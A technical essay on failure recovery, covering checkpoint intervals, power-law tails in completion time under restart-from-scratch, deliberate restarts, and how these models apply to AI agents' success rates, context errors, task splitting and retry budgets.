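The linear formulas assume that every saved state is correct, that the system can restore it, and that the system notices each failure before the next save. A computer may not be able to tell whether a saved state is correct as easily as Hora can see whether a subassembly has held together.

As in the earlier example of the corrupted number, an error noticed after the next save forces the job back to an older checkpoint. If storage holds only the last few checkpoints and the error is older than all of them, the job has to start again from scratch. Aupy and colleagues calculate this risk. Suppose the eight-hour job saves every hour, keeps three checkpoints, and detects errors after random delays that follow an exponential distribution. Their approximation, which overestimates the risk, gives about a 0.3% chance of starting over if the average delay is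 15 minutes, and 64% if it is one hour.

Longer jobs face this risk in every segment, so the expected time grows exponentially again even though the checkpoint spacing is fixed. With the one-hour delay, the approximation gives an average of about 2.8 runs from the beginning for the eight-hour job and about 26,000 for an 80-hour job. Saving more often increases the risk, because three checkpoints made 15 minutes apart reach back less than an hour. Aupy and colleagues therefore set a minimum interval between checkpoints as well as an optimal one.

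Keeping every checkpoint removes the need to start from scratch only if the operator can work out when the error occurred. In failed runs by AI agents, Wang and colleagues found a median delay of 67% of the run, which would leave the error in six or seven of ten evenly spaced checkpoints.

Aupy and colleagues propose checking the work immediately before saving it, so that the latest checked copy is always correct and the job never has to go back further. An error may still go unnoticed until the end of its segment, so every attempt takes the full τ. If checks and saves take no time, the mean total is t·e^(λτ), which is still linear in t. For the eight-hour job, that is 16 hours instead of 11.5 with hourly checkpoints, and 9.5 hours instead of 8.7 with one every 15 minutes. If checks take much longer than saves, several saves can share one check, provided that the last save comes straight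 after it. All of this relies on a check that catches every error, which is easier to find for a corrupted file than for a bad decision.

Even a correct copy is useless if the failure destroys it. Jayasekara, Harwood and Karunasekera (2019), in *Optimal Multi-Level Interval-based Checkpointing for Exascale Stream Processing Systems*, consider systems that make quick copies in a machine's own memory and occasional, slower copies in external storage. The copies in memory are enough when a single process crashes, but they disappear if the whole machine fails. If each save goes to memory with probability q and to external storage otherwise, a machine failure destroys q/(1 − q) completed segments on average, in addition to the unfinished one. If saves are hourly and each has a one-in-ten chance of going to external storage, the average loss includes nine hours of saved work.

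## Power-law tails in total completion time

For a job of fixed length, completion times far above the mean are exponentially rare. But most machines run jobs of many lengths, and the occasional long job takes exponentially more time than the rest. Suppose job lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, and failures occur at a constant rate, once every two hours on average. The table compares how rare long jobs are with how long they take if every failure restarts them from scratch.

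| Job length | Share of jobs at least this long | Mean total for a job of this length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 14% | 3.4 hours |
| 4 hours | 1.8% | 12.8 hours |
| 6 hours | 0.25% | 38 hours |
| 8 hours | 0.034% | 107 hours |
| 10 hours | 0.0045% | 295 hours |

Each extra two hours of length makes a job about 7.4 times rarer and, once jobs are long, multiplies the mean total completion time by about 2.7. Since 7.4 is the square of 2.7, completion times ten times as long are only about a hundred times rarer. Total completion time therefore has a power-law tail with exponent 2, although neither job lengths nor failure times have a heavy tail. This would not happen under the replace policy, which swaps a long job that fails for a new draw that is probably shorter.

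### Deriving the exponent

By the earlier formula, the mean total time for a very long job is about E[U]/S(t). The number of attempts is geometric with a large mean, and such a number behaves much like an exponential random variable, so the total time is roughly exponential as well:

P(X > x | t) ≈ exp(−x · S(t)/E[U]).

If job lengths have density f, averaging over them gives

P(X > x) ≈ ∫ f(t) · exp(−x · S(t)/E[U]) dt.

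The approximation holds for a long job when x is a fixed multiple of that job's mean, but the average over job lengths is an integral that covers all lengths at a single x. In their 2008 paper, Asmussen and colleagues bound the true probability between two versions of the integral, one with x slightly increased and one with x slightly reduced, then let the difference shrink to zero. The poor fit for short jobs does not matter because jobs shorter than any given length contribute only an exponentially small amount.

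Now let job lengths be exponential with rate ν and let failures have a constant hazard λ. The integral becomes

∫ νe^(−νt) · exp(−λx · e^(−λt)) dt.

Substitute y = λx · e^(−λt) and write α = ν/λ. Then e^(−νt) equals (y/λx)^α, and the integral turns into

α/(λx)^α · ∫ y^(α−1) e^(−y) dy, taken from 0 to λx.

For large x the remaining integral approaches Γ(α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Since αΓ(α) = Γ(α+1),

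P(X > x) ≈ Γ(α+1)/(λx)^α.

The exponent α = ν/λ is the mean time to failure divided by the mean job length. In the example it is 2, and the formula reduces to 8/x², with x in hours. The probability that a job takes more than 100 hours is then about 8 in 10,000. Numerical integration gives a value closer to 6 in 10,000, because the formula becomes exact only as x grows large. At 1,000 hours the formula gives 8 in a million, with an error of about 4%. Without failures, the probability that a job takes more than 100 hours would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

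The mean completion time for exponential lengths is 1/(ν − λ), or two hours here. The variance is infinite, so estimates of it from past jobs do not converge. Among 10,000 such jobs, the longest would typically take about ten hours on a machine that never failed, but the slowest to finish on this machine typically takes about 320 hours. Asmussen and colleagues point out that this matters for parallel computing, where a job split into parts finishes only when its slowest part does.

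*Importance Sampling for Failure Recovery Probabilities in Computing and Data Transmission* (Asmussen, 2008) shows that a job whose completion time x is very long has a length of about ln(λx)/λ, plus a random amount that does not grow with x. In the example, about nine in ten of the jobs that take more than 100 hours to complete are between five and ten hours long. These lengths are at the upper end but otherwise unremarkable. Asmussen uses the result to speed up simulations by deliberately generating such lengths and correcting for how rare they are.

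### When the mean is infinite

The mean completion time grows without limit as the failure rate rises toward the rate parameter of the job-length distribution. If jobs have a mean length of one hour, the mean completion time is two hours when the machine fails every two hours on average, five hours when it fails every 75 minutes, and 11 hours when it fails every 66 minutes. When it fails every 60 minutes, α is 1 and the mean completion time is infinite, although each job still finishes with probability 1.

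Sodre studies how this affects a machine with an endless queue of jobs. He defines asymptotic efficiency as the total time the jobs would have taken without failures, divided by the total time they took, in the limit of infinitely many jobs. In the simplest case, this is the mean job length divided by the mean completion time. For exponential job lengths, the efficiency is 1 − 1/α, so the machine in the example spends half its time on attempts that fail. When α ≤ 1, the efficiency is zero.

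For other distributions, whether the efficiency is zero or positive depends on the tails of two probabilities: S(t), the probability that an attempt survives to time t, and G(t), the probability that a job is longer than t. The efficiency is zero if G(t) ≥ S(t) for all sufficiently large t. It is positive if there is a fixed β < 1 such that S(t) > G(t)^β for all sufficiently large t. Sodre's result holds even if the lengths of successive jobs are dependent, so long jobs may come in clusters.

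Work continues even when the long-run efficiency is zero. At α = 1, the useful share of the time after n jobs falls roughly as 1/ln n, so it halves only when the number of jobs is squared. An operator could watch such a machine for months and see a seemingly stable, rather poor efficiency that drops slightly whenever an unusually long job comes along.

### How general the heavy tail is

Fiorini, Sheahan and Lipsky found in 2005 that exponential job lengths and exponential failure times could produce a power-law tail in completion time. They then derived the moments of X and showed that those of order α and above are infinite. Jelenković and Tan reached the power-law result independently in 2007, for data networks that resend a message after each failed transmission. Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues recount that Jelenković and Tan first proved that the number of restarts has a power-law tail,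 then extended the result to completion time. Jelenković and Tan also showed that a power law appears whenever the hazard of the job lengths is proportional to the hazard of the failures, so the distributions need not be exponential and can even be bell-shaped.

Asmussen and colleagues extended these findings in 2008. Their simplest case is one where job lengths and failure times have the same distribution, whatever it is, provided its mean is finite. Then

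P(X > x) ≈ E[U]/x for large x.

When task lengths and failure times have the same distribution, the power-law exponent is 1. A job fails at least n times exactly when its length T is larger than each of the first n failure times. T is then the largest of n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of at least n failures is 1/(n + 1). The mean number of failures is the sum of these chances, which is infinite. Asmussen and colleagues call this case a curiosity, because nothing about real systems would make the two distributions equal.

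The case where job lengths and times to failure have the same distribution is still a useful reference point. In that case S(T), the chance that one attempt at a randomly chosen job succeeds, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The tail depends only on how many jobs have a chance of success close to zero. Those jobs may be hard for reasons other than length, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks for an AI agent could produce the same tail.

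The most general result in the 2008 paper is that completion times have a heavy tail whenever job lengths have no upper limit. This follows because γ shrinks towards zero as a job gets longer. For any exponential, jobs beyond some length have completion times whose tail falls more slowly. Some fraction of jobs exceed that length, so the tail for all jobs together is also heavier than that exponential. This holds however light the tail of the job lengths is.

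Some heavy tails are not power laws, and some have a finite mean. Asmussen and colleagues derive the tail's shape for four combinations. In the table, a, b, p and q are positive constants.

| Chance that a job is longer than t | Chance that an attempt survives to t | Chance that the total exceeds x |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−a·t^p) | e^(−b·t^q) | exp(−c·(ln x)^(p/q)), with c = a/b^(p/q) |
| t^(−a) | t^(−b) | x^(−a/b) |
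| t^(−a) | e^(−b·t^q) | (ln x)^(−a/q) |
| e^(−a·t^p) | t^(−b) | exp(−x^(p/(p+b))) |

The expressions omit constant factors and other details. For the first three rows, the theorem gives the logarithm of the probability with an error that becomes negligible relative to that logarithm as x grows. For the last row, it gives only the power of x in the logarithm.

The first row includes the exponential case, where p and q are both 1 and the expression becomes x^(−a/b). If p and q are equal but different from 1, the tail is still a power law with exponent a/b, as Jelenković and Tan had found for bell-shaped distributions. But if job lengths are bell-shaped (p = 2) and the hazard is constant (q = 1), the tail is exp(−c·(ln x)²). This is lighter than any power law, so the mean and variance are finite, but heavier than any exponential, so a user would still see some very long delays.

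The third row is the worst. For example, if job lengths have a power-law tail of exponent 2 and a mean of one hour, no job is shorter than half an hour and the chance that a job is longer than t hours is (0.5/t)². If failures also come at a constant rate, every two hours on average, about 3 jobs in 10,000 take more than a million hours to finish, or more than a century. These jobs would take only about 27 hours or more without failures. The mean total time grows exponentially with job length, so a job needs to be only 14 hours longer for its total time to be a thousand times longer. When job lengths follow a power law, those extra 14 hours are only moderately unlikely.

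In the last row, the failure times are heavy-tailed, as in the earlier example of a falling hazard. With that example's exponent of 2 and exponential job lengths, the chance that the completion time exceeds x falls roughly like exp(−x^(1/3)), so all moments are finite. Heavy-tailed job lengths therefore make completion times worse and heavy-tailed failure times make them better, and the exponents in the table depend on the balance between the two.

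Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues study a server that slows down during interruptions instead of stopping, and restarts the current job from scratch each time its speed changes. Completion times can still have a power-law tail when job lengths are exponential, because a job eventually arrives that is so long it is unlikely to finish within a single fast or slow period.

### Jobs with a maximum length

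One objection is that the power law is an artefact of assuming, for convenience, that job lengths have no upper limit. In practice, networks limit the size of a packet, computing centres limit running times, and people abandon tasks that take too long. With an upper limit on job length, the tail of X is eventually exponential and every moment is finite.

Jelenković and Skiani (2012), in *Uniform Approximation of the Distribution for the Number of Retransmissions*, study packets of bounded size. They truncate an unbounded size distribution at a limit b and count how many transmissions a packet needs. Their approximation follows a power law for small and moderate numbers of attempts, then falls exponentially. The change comes at around 1/S(b) attempts, or somewhat later, because until then the largest packets still have a fair chance of being unfinished. The formula was almost indistinguishable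 from the results of simulations with at least 100 million packets per setting.

One of their settings has the same ratio of failure time to job length as the α = 2 example. If that machine rejects jobs longer than eight hours, it excludes only about one in 3,000. Their exact formula for whole-number exponents gives these figures.

| Number of attempts | Chance of needing more, no maximum length | Chance of needing more, eight-hour maximum |
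|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.9 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 in a million | 4 in 10 trillion |

Up to about 100 attempts, or roughly 200 hours, a user could hardly tell the two cases apart. Far beyond that, the limit makes a very large difference, but runs that long are so rare that few users would ever see one. Jelenković and Skiani put the end of the power-law range at about 100 attempts for the eight-hour limit, 15 for a four-hour limit and 6 for a two-hour limit. Each extra two hours in the limit therefore multiplies this range by about 2.7. For a given exponent, the range is also longer when failure times have a lighter tail, because S(b) is then smaller.

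The 2008 paper shows that if job lengths have a maximum b, the far tail of X falls exponentially at the rate γ for a job of length b. A power of x also multiplies the exponential, making the tail fall slightly faster. For the eight-hour limit, the exponential part halves every 70 hours.

A limit on job length also makes an infinite mean finite, but the mean can still be very large. Suppose jobs average one hour before the limit is applied and failures come every half hour on average, so that α is 1/2. A ten-hour limit removes only one job in 22,000, and the mean completion time is then about 11,000 hours. An 11-hour limit would make it about 30,000 hours. The mean depends almost entirely on where the limit lies, and typical jobs hardly affect it.

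So the objection is correct about the extreme tail and about whether moments exist. But it doesn't help an operator whose longest jobs last many half-lives, because the power law then describes most of the delays they will see.

### What checkpoints change

Suppose every job, whatever its length, is split into m equal parts with a checkpoint after each. If job lengths are exponential with rate ν, the length of a part is exponential with rate mν, and the tail exponent becomes mν/λ, or mα. Because the parts are equal, a long job has m long parts, which changes the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent. The mean completion time becomes 1/(ν − λ/m).

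When job lengths and failure times both average one hour, the mean completion time is infinite without checkpoints and two hours with a single checkpoint halfway through the job. The variance is still infinite with one checkpoint, but it becomes finite when the job is divided into three parts. Completion times keep a power-law tail for any fixed number of parts m, because a sufficiently long job still has parts that are unlikely to finish before a failure.

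Asmussen's 2015 slides give a different exponent for this scheme, α + m − 1, which would mean that each checkpoint adds 1 to the exponent. This formula agrees with mα when α = 1, but it cannot be right in general. With α = 0.4 and two equal parts, it gives 1.4, which implies a finite mean completion time. However, the mean for a job of length t grows like e^(λt/2), so its average over exponential job lengths is infinite whenever ν ≤ λ/2, as it is here. The exponent mα = 0.8 is consistent with an infinite mean.

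*Checkpointing in Failure Recovery in Computing and Data Transmission* also finds that splitting jobs of random, unbounded length into K parts leaves a power-like tail, and concludes that checkpointing has a limited effect. This conclusion applies to a fixed number of checkpoints. Checkpoints at fixed intervals do better. The 2015 slides show that they make the tail of X exponential when job lengths are exponential or similar.

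The tail becomes light because no segment is longer than τ, so the time to finish each one has an exponentially falling tail. The number of segments in a job is random, but with exponential job lengths it also has a light tail, and so does the total time. In the example with α = 2, hourly checkpoints that take no time to save reduce the mean from 2 hours to 1.24, but their effect on the tail is much larger. The chance of exceeding x now halves with roughly every extra hour, and the chance of exceeding 100 hours drops from about 6 in 10,000 to on the order of 1 in 10³⁰.

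If job lengths have a power-law tail with exponent α, completion times under fixed checkpoint spacing have a power-law tail with the same exponent, because total time is then roughly proportional to job length. Restarting such jobs from scratch is far worse, because the probability that completion time exceeds x then falls only as a power of ln x.

Checkpoints at random positions help much less than evenly spaced ones. The earlier example was an eight-hour job with a half-life of one hour. Without checkpoints, the chance that it is still running after x hours eventually halves every 250 hours. Seven evenly spaced checkpoints shorten that halving time to half an hour, apart from a factor that grows like x⁷. If the seven checkpoints fall at random moments, Asmussen's slides show that the exponential rate is the same as with no checkpoints, and the chance is smaller only by a factor of 1/x⁷.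 This is because there is always a small chance that the checkpoints all fall close to one end, which leaves a gap almost as long as the whole job.

In a job of unlimited length, random gaps between checkpoints can bring back an infinite mean. Sodre considers exponentially distributed gaps. If failures are at least as frequent as checkpoints, the mean time to get past the first checkpoint is infinite. This happens for the same reason as with whole jobs, because some gaps are very long and the mean time to cross a gap grows exponentially with its length. If a program saves its work whenever it reaches a convenient point, its completion time may therefore have a heavy tail despite many checkpoints, unless something limits the longest gap.

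## What recovery resets: the work, the draw and the risk

Starting over makes long jobs exponentially slow, but programmers restart some programs on purpose to make them faster. Suppose half of a program's runs take one minute and the other half take 100, for an average of 50.5 minutes, and the operator restarts any run that hasn't finished after one minute. If the running time depends on random choices the program makes, each new run has an even chance of being short, so the program needs two attempts on average, or two minutes. But if the running time depends on the input, so that half the inputs need one minute and half need 100, runs on the slow inputs never finish. The records of past running times look the same in both cases, so the operator can't tell from them whether restarting will help.

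Restarting always discards the work done so far. It saves time only if it also draws a new running time, as under the replace rule, and if the operator can choose when to give up on a slow run. Neither condition holds when a crash forces a job of fixed length to restart.

### Restarting to save time

Let T be the running time, drawn afresh on each attempt, and let the operator restart after a time limit c. By a formula of Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, the mean total time is

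E[X] = E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

The restart formula for crashes has the same form, but here the operator can set c wherever it gives the lowest mean.

Pal and Reuveni also prove that no random schedule of restarts gives a lower mean completion time than the best fixed limit. The mean under a random limit is a weighted average of the means under fixed limits, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

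Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman had studied the same problem in 1993 for programs that run in discrete steps. If the distribution of T is known, repeating the best fixed limit is optimal. For the usual case, where it is unknown, they proposed limits that follow the sequence

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two runs of one length, the program does a run of twice that length. It therefore spends about the same total time on each length it has reached, and the number of different lengths grows only with the logarithm of the time spent. If the best strategy takes time ℓ on average, this one takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ. No strategy that doesn't know the distribution in advance can guarantee a better rate, as *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) recounts. That paper uses restarts to speed up programs that plan movements by random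 sampling.

There is a simple test for restarts that come rarely and at random moments. Pal and Reuveni show that they shorten the mean if the standard deviation of T is larger than its mean, and lengthen it if the standard deviation is smaller. Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, explain the rule with a bus stop. A passenger who arrives at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one. In the same way, a random restart is more likely to interrupt a long run. Without the restart, that run would have needed a further

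(E[T]/2) · (1 + CV²)

on average, where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A new run needs E[T], so restarting saves time when CV is above 1. In one of their examples CV is √5, so an interrupted run would have needed three times the mean. (They give 1.6 times, apparently because they forgot to square the √5.)

The test does not cover frequent restarts. In the opening example, the standard deviation is 49.5 minutes, just below the mean of 50.5, so rare random restarts make the program slightly slower. But random restarts once a minute on average cut the mean to 4.4 minutes, and the fixed limit of one minute cuts it to two.

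### How restarts affect long delays

Eliazar and Reuveni (2020), in *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart*, ask when a fixed time limit makes very long delays rarer. Their hazard rate measures the chance of finishing rather than failing, so "completion rate" is a clearer name. Restarting every c hours repeats the completion rate of the first c hours. If the average rate over those hours is higher than the rate an uninterrupted run approaches after a very long time, restarting makes extreme delays rarer, with a greater reduction further out in the tail. Extreme delays become more common if the average is lower.

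Any time limit therefore helps if the completion rate falls throughout the run, and hurts if the rate rises throughout. This is true of both the mean completion time and the tail. If the rate is constant, restarts make no difference.

Suppose a program's chance of running for more than t hours is (1 + t)^(−2), a power law with a mean of one hour. One run in 121 takes more than ten hours. If the operator restarts the program every hour until it finishes, and each attempt draws a new running time, three-quarters of attempts finish within the hour, the mean drops to 40 minutes, and only about one job in a million takes more than ten hours. Restarting can therefore remove a power-law tail, although it can also create one when a job has to repeat the same work after each crash.

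The extreme tail doesn't always matter, though. In the opening example, no run takes more than 100 minutes without restarts, whereas with a one-minute limit the program has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of taking longer. Restarting is worse by the tail criterion, but that chance is too small for any operator to care about.

### A fixed task and a new path

An AI agent that restarts the same task usually takes different steps, because language models normally generate text partly at random. An agent that looked for a bug in the wrong file may look in the right one next time, but a missing password will stop it again.

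Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its tasks on the first attempt. If every attempt at every task has an even chance of success, five attempts per task will solve 97% of them. If the agent always solves one half of the tasks and never the other, five attempts still solve only 50%. The single-attempt success rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires running each task several times.

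Running times pooled over many tasks may have a large standard deviation only because some tasks are longer than others. A time limit based on them would cut off the long tasks every time, like the long inputs in the opening example.

### Whether a fresh start is safer

A recovery may also reset the hazard to its value at the start of an attempt. This makes no difference if the hazard is constant. If the hazard falls with age, the reset returns the job to its riskiest period, and if the hazard rises with age, the reset lowers the risk of failure.

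The effect can be very large in machines with many processors. After one processor fails, the operator can renew only that one or reboot them all. For the Weibull failure times mentioned earlier, the survival function is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. For p processors with a mean time to failure μ each, Bougeret and colleagues find that the machine fails every μ/p on average if only the failed processor is renewed, and every μ/p^(1/κ) if all of them are, leaving out downtime. With 65,536 processors that last 125 years on average and κ = 0.7, that is one failure every 17 hours if the operator renews one processor and one every nine minutes if the operator renews them all.

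In *Checkpointing strategies to protect parallel jobs from non-memoryless fail-stop errors*, Benoit, Perotin and colleagues (2022) point out that several recent papers wrongly treat the whole machine as new after each failure. Their method places checkpoints to maximize the expected efficiency until the next failure. In simulations where new processors were especially likely to fail, it cut execution time by a factor of 1.9 on average compared with the Young/Daly interval, and by a factor of up to 4.2 on recently installed machines.

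Software that degrades as it runs, for example by using up memory, has the opposite problem. With the earlier survival function 2^(−t²), a program that saves its work and restarts every hour raises its chance of running eight hours without a failure from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to 1 in 256.

### Errors that stay in the context

An agent's performance can degrade too, because its context fills up with its own earlier output. Resuming from a checkpoint of the conversation brings back any errors the conversation contained. Giving only the saved files to a new agent keeps the work but clears the context.

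*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether past errors cause new ones. The researchers gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. At turn 100, accuracy was below its initial level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no more resistant to the effect of earlier errors, but thinking models, which reason at length before answering, were unaffected.

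Performance declines even when the history has no errors, which suggests that the hazard rises with the length of the context. Past errors raise the hazard only in tasks where an agent can make a mistake and still succeed, because if a single error ruins the attempt, an attempt that hasn't failed yet has no errors in its context.

Later work casts doubt on the claim that thinking removes the effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. On another competition, GPT-5 did slightly better with a wrong solution than without one.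 Each competition supplied only 10 to 21 problems, so the small differences are unreliable, but the open models' large drops appear across many tasks.

Telling the open models that the solution was wrong generally did not restore their accuracy. The wrong solutions often came from other models, so this only partly tests how models respond to their own errors. But Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, and its accuracy fell from round to round. A majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

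Two other papers are less conclusive. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve each of a set of spatial-reasoning problems with and without wrong answers in earlier turns. With two wrong answers, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The errors seem to have changed which problems were hard for the models, but a correlation doesn't show how far accuracy fell. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that in most of its tasks, parts of a long answer are less likely to be correct when more of the earlier parts are wrong. This holds for reasoning models as well as others. Hard questions would produce the same pattern even if early errors didn't affect later parts, so this is weaker evidence than the rewritten histories.

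A clean context therefore probably still helps thinking models. In mathematics, the benefit seems to be a few percentage points at most for the strongest models Cheng and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. The effect could also be larger in long agent tasks than in single problems.

### Splitting a plan among fresh agents

A new agent has a clean context, but it also has to familiarize itself with the task, and its hazard may be highest while it does so. One argument made in 2026 is that dividing a long plan among fresh agents is therefore worse than letting one agent retry the whole plan.

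If n fresh agents each take an equal segment of a plan of length t, the chance that all of them succeed at the first attempt is

S(t/n)ⁿ = exp(−n^(1−κ) · (t/s)^κ).

When κ is below 1, the factor n^(1−κ) is greater than 1, so splitting lowers the chance. Splitting has no effect when κ is 1 and raises the chance when κ is above 1, as with the program that restarted itself every hour.

In the argument, κ = 0.7 and a single agent succeeds half the time at 40-hour tasks. It has a 16% chance of completing a 160-hour plan. Each of ten fresh agents has a 69% chance of completing a 16-hour segment, but the chance that all ten succeed is 2.6%. The single agent then gets ten attempts, which give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The argument's conclusion is that retrying is better by a factor of 30 or more.

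That comparison is unfair because the ten agents get no retries. They do 160 hours of work in total, while the single agent may do up to 1,600. The author accepts that a chain of short tasks would almost certainly finish in about 230 hours if the agents retried each task until it succeeded. But the author counts this as trade between independent agents, not as one plan.

Suppose instead that a check follows each of the n segments and a failed segment is repeated. If failures are detected only at the check, the mean total is t · exp((t/(ns))^κ), compared with t · exp((t/s)^κ) for the undivided plan. The exponent is smaller for any n above 1, whatever κ is, so splitting always lowers the mean total in this model, as long as checks and handovers add nothing to it.

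| Who does the 160-hour plan | Chance of no failure in one pass | Mean hours until finished |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, starting over after a failure | 16% | 997 |
| A fresh agent for each 16-hour segment, failed segments repeated | 2.6% | 230 |
| One agent, checked every 16 hours and replaced only after a failure | 16% | 202 |

The argument is right that, under a falling hazard, an agent that has done well so far is worth keeping. The last row shows that replacing it at every checkpoint adds about 29 hours, far less than the nearly 800 hours saved by not having to repeat the whole plan.

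Splitting the task saves less if failures are noticed immediately. The mean is then 384 hours for the single agent and 187 for the fresh agents, and handovers can cancel that saving. If the 140 hours of coordination assumed in the argument are spread evenly, each segment takes 30 hours instead of 16, and the mean for the fresh agents rises to 383 hours, about the same as for the single agent. If failures are noticed only at the checks, it rises to 529 hours, still far below the single agent's 997. All of these figures depend on being able to divide the plan into parts whose results can be checked separately, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

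The falling hazard may also come from differences between tasks rather than from the agent's age. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce exactly the same Weibull curve with κ below 1, because the runs that last longest without failing are mostly on easy tasks. A fresh agent taking over a task would then face the same hazard as the old one, so ten fresh agents would have the same 16% chance as one. Replacing the agent halfway through a random selection of runs and comparing their failure rates with those of the other runs would help distinguish the two explanations.

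## From completion time to success rate under a limited budget

The mean completion times so far assume that work continues until the job is finished. In practice, a deadline or a spending limit often ends it first. If the budget is B, in the same unit as the total completion time X, the job succeeds when X is at most B, and its success rate is

P(X ≤ B).

Asmussen and colleagues study the tail of X partly because, if a system aborts every job that takes longer than x, P(X > x) is the share of jobs it aborts. Under a constant hazard that share is never zero, because repeated failures can push a job past any time budget. For the same reason, when the number of failures has no limit, *Energy-aware checkpointing of divisible tasks with soft or hard deadlines* (2013) considers only soft deadlines, which a job has to meet on average.

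A reliability curve, which plots success rate against task length, depends on how often the agent fails, what happens after a failure, and when the work has to stop. In the simplest case, the agent gets one attempt and just enough time to finish it, so its success rate on a task of length t is e^(−λt). *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) shows that doubling the task length then squares the success rate. The longest task with an 80% success rate is about a third of the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For a 99% success rate, it is about a seventieth. These ratios no longer hold if the agent gets a second attempt.

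The time budget can change which of two agents has the higher success rate. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs in code without running that code, and counts unfinished runs as failures. At the shortest time limit, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 6.0% of tasks and another model on 9.7%. With a limit five times as long, Claude reached 34.3% and the other model 23.0%.

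### Repeating the whole task

Suppose an agent may attempt the whole task k times, and a reliable check recognizes a correct result. If the attempts are independent, which real agents' attempts often aren't, they all fail with probability (1 − e^(−λt))^k. The success rate is therefore

1 − (1 − e^(−λt))^k.

Setting this to one half gives e^(−λt) = 1 − 2^(−1/k), so the 50% horizon is

−log₂(1 − 2^(−1/k)) half-lives.

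For large k this is close to log₂ k + 0.53. Horizons at other success rates can be calculated the same way, and the table gives them all in half-lives.

| Attempts allowed | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 7.8 |

Beyond the first few attempts, allowing ten times as many lengthens any of these horizons by only about 3.3 half-lives. This reflects the exponential growth of the mean completion time. If each extra half-life of work doubles the budget needed, then doubling the budget extends the horizon by one half-life.

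Retries help more when the required success rate is high. Ten attempts multiply the 50% horizon by about four but the 99% horizon by about a hundred. For someone who needs 99% reliability on short tasks, retrying the whole task may be enough.

Attempts need not run to the end. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, consider an agent with a total budget of B model calls that starts over after every c calls. The budget then covers q full attempts and a last one of r calls. If F(c) is the chance that an attempt succeeds within c calls, the success rate is

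1 − (1 − F(c))^q · (1 − F(r)).

As with the earlier time limits on slow programs, no cutoff below B is best for every task. For example, an agent that always needs 21 calls never succeeds with a cutoff of 20.

A limited budget also makes it harder to judge a monitor that stops runs that seem to be failing, because the new attempt gets only what remains of the budget. In a calculation by Jain and Vedam, a monitor that is right 90% of the time can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on the new attempt's chance of success. Their figures fit a case where half of all attempts would fail and the monitor is equally accurate on good and bad ones. It then stops half of all attempts, including 5% of the total that would have succeeded. If the new attempts never succeed, the success rate falls by those 5 points. If 80% of them succeed, they add 40 points,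 for a net gain of 35.

### A budget that grows with the task

People usually allow more time for longer tasks. Let the budget be b times the job length, so that B = bt, and let the job save a correct state after every τ hours of work. Its total time is the sum of t/τ independent segment times with the same mean. From the earlier formula, the mean cost per hour of work is

m = (e^(λτ) − 1)/(λτ).

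By the law of large numbers, X/t approaches m as the task gets longer. The success rate therefore tends to one if b is larger than m and to zero if b is smaller. At b = m, it tends to one half.

If each segment is one half-life long and failures are detected immediately, m is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. Its reciprocal, about 69%, is the efficiency Sodre defines, with each segment treated as a job.

If failures show only at the end of a segment, the threshold rises to 2. Each attempt at a segment then takes one half-life and succeeds with probability 1/2, so the success rate is easy to calculate exactly. A task of 16 half-lives with a budget of 32 half-lives succeeds if at least 16 of 32 attempts succeed.

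| Task length | Checkpoints, budget 1.5 times the length | Checkpoints, 2 times | Checkpoints, 3 times | Starting over, 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 half-lives | 34% | 64% | 93% | 18% |
| 8 half-lives | 19% | 60% | 97% | 1.2% |
| 16 half-lives | 7.6% | 57% | 99.3% | 0.005% |
| 32 half-lives | 1.5% | 55% | over 99.9% | less than one in a billion |

The success rate can rise with task length, even though a longer task has more chances to fail. The reserve grows in proportion to the task, while good and bad luck partly cancel out over many segments.

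When the budget is near the threshold, the success rate changes slowly with task length. With immediate detection, the threshold is 1.44 times the task's length. With a budget just above that, at 1.5 times the length, the success rate is about 80% for a task of 100 half-lives and passes 99% only for much longer tasks.

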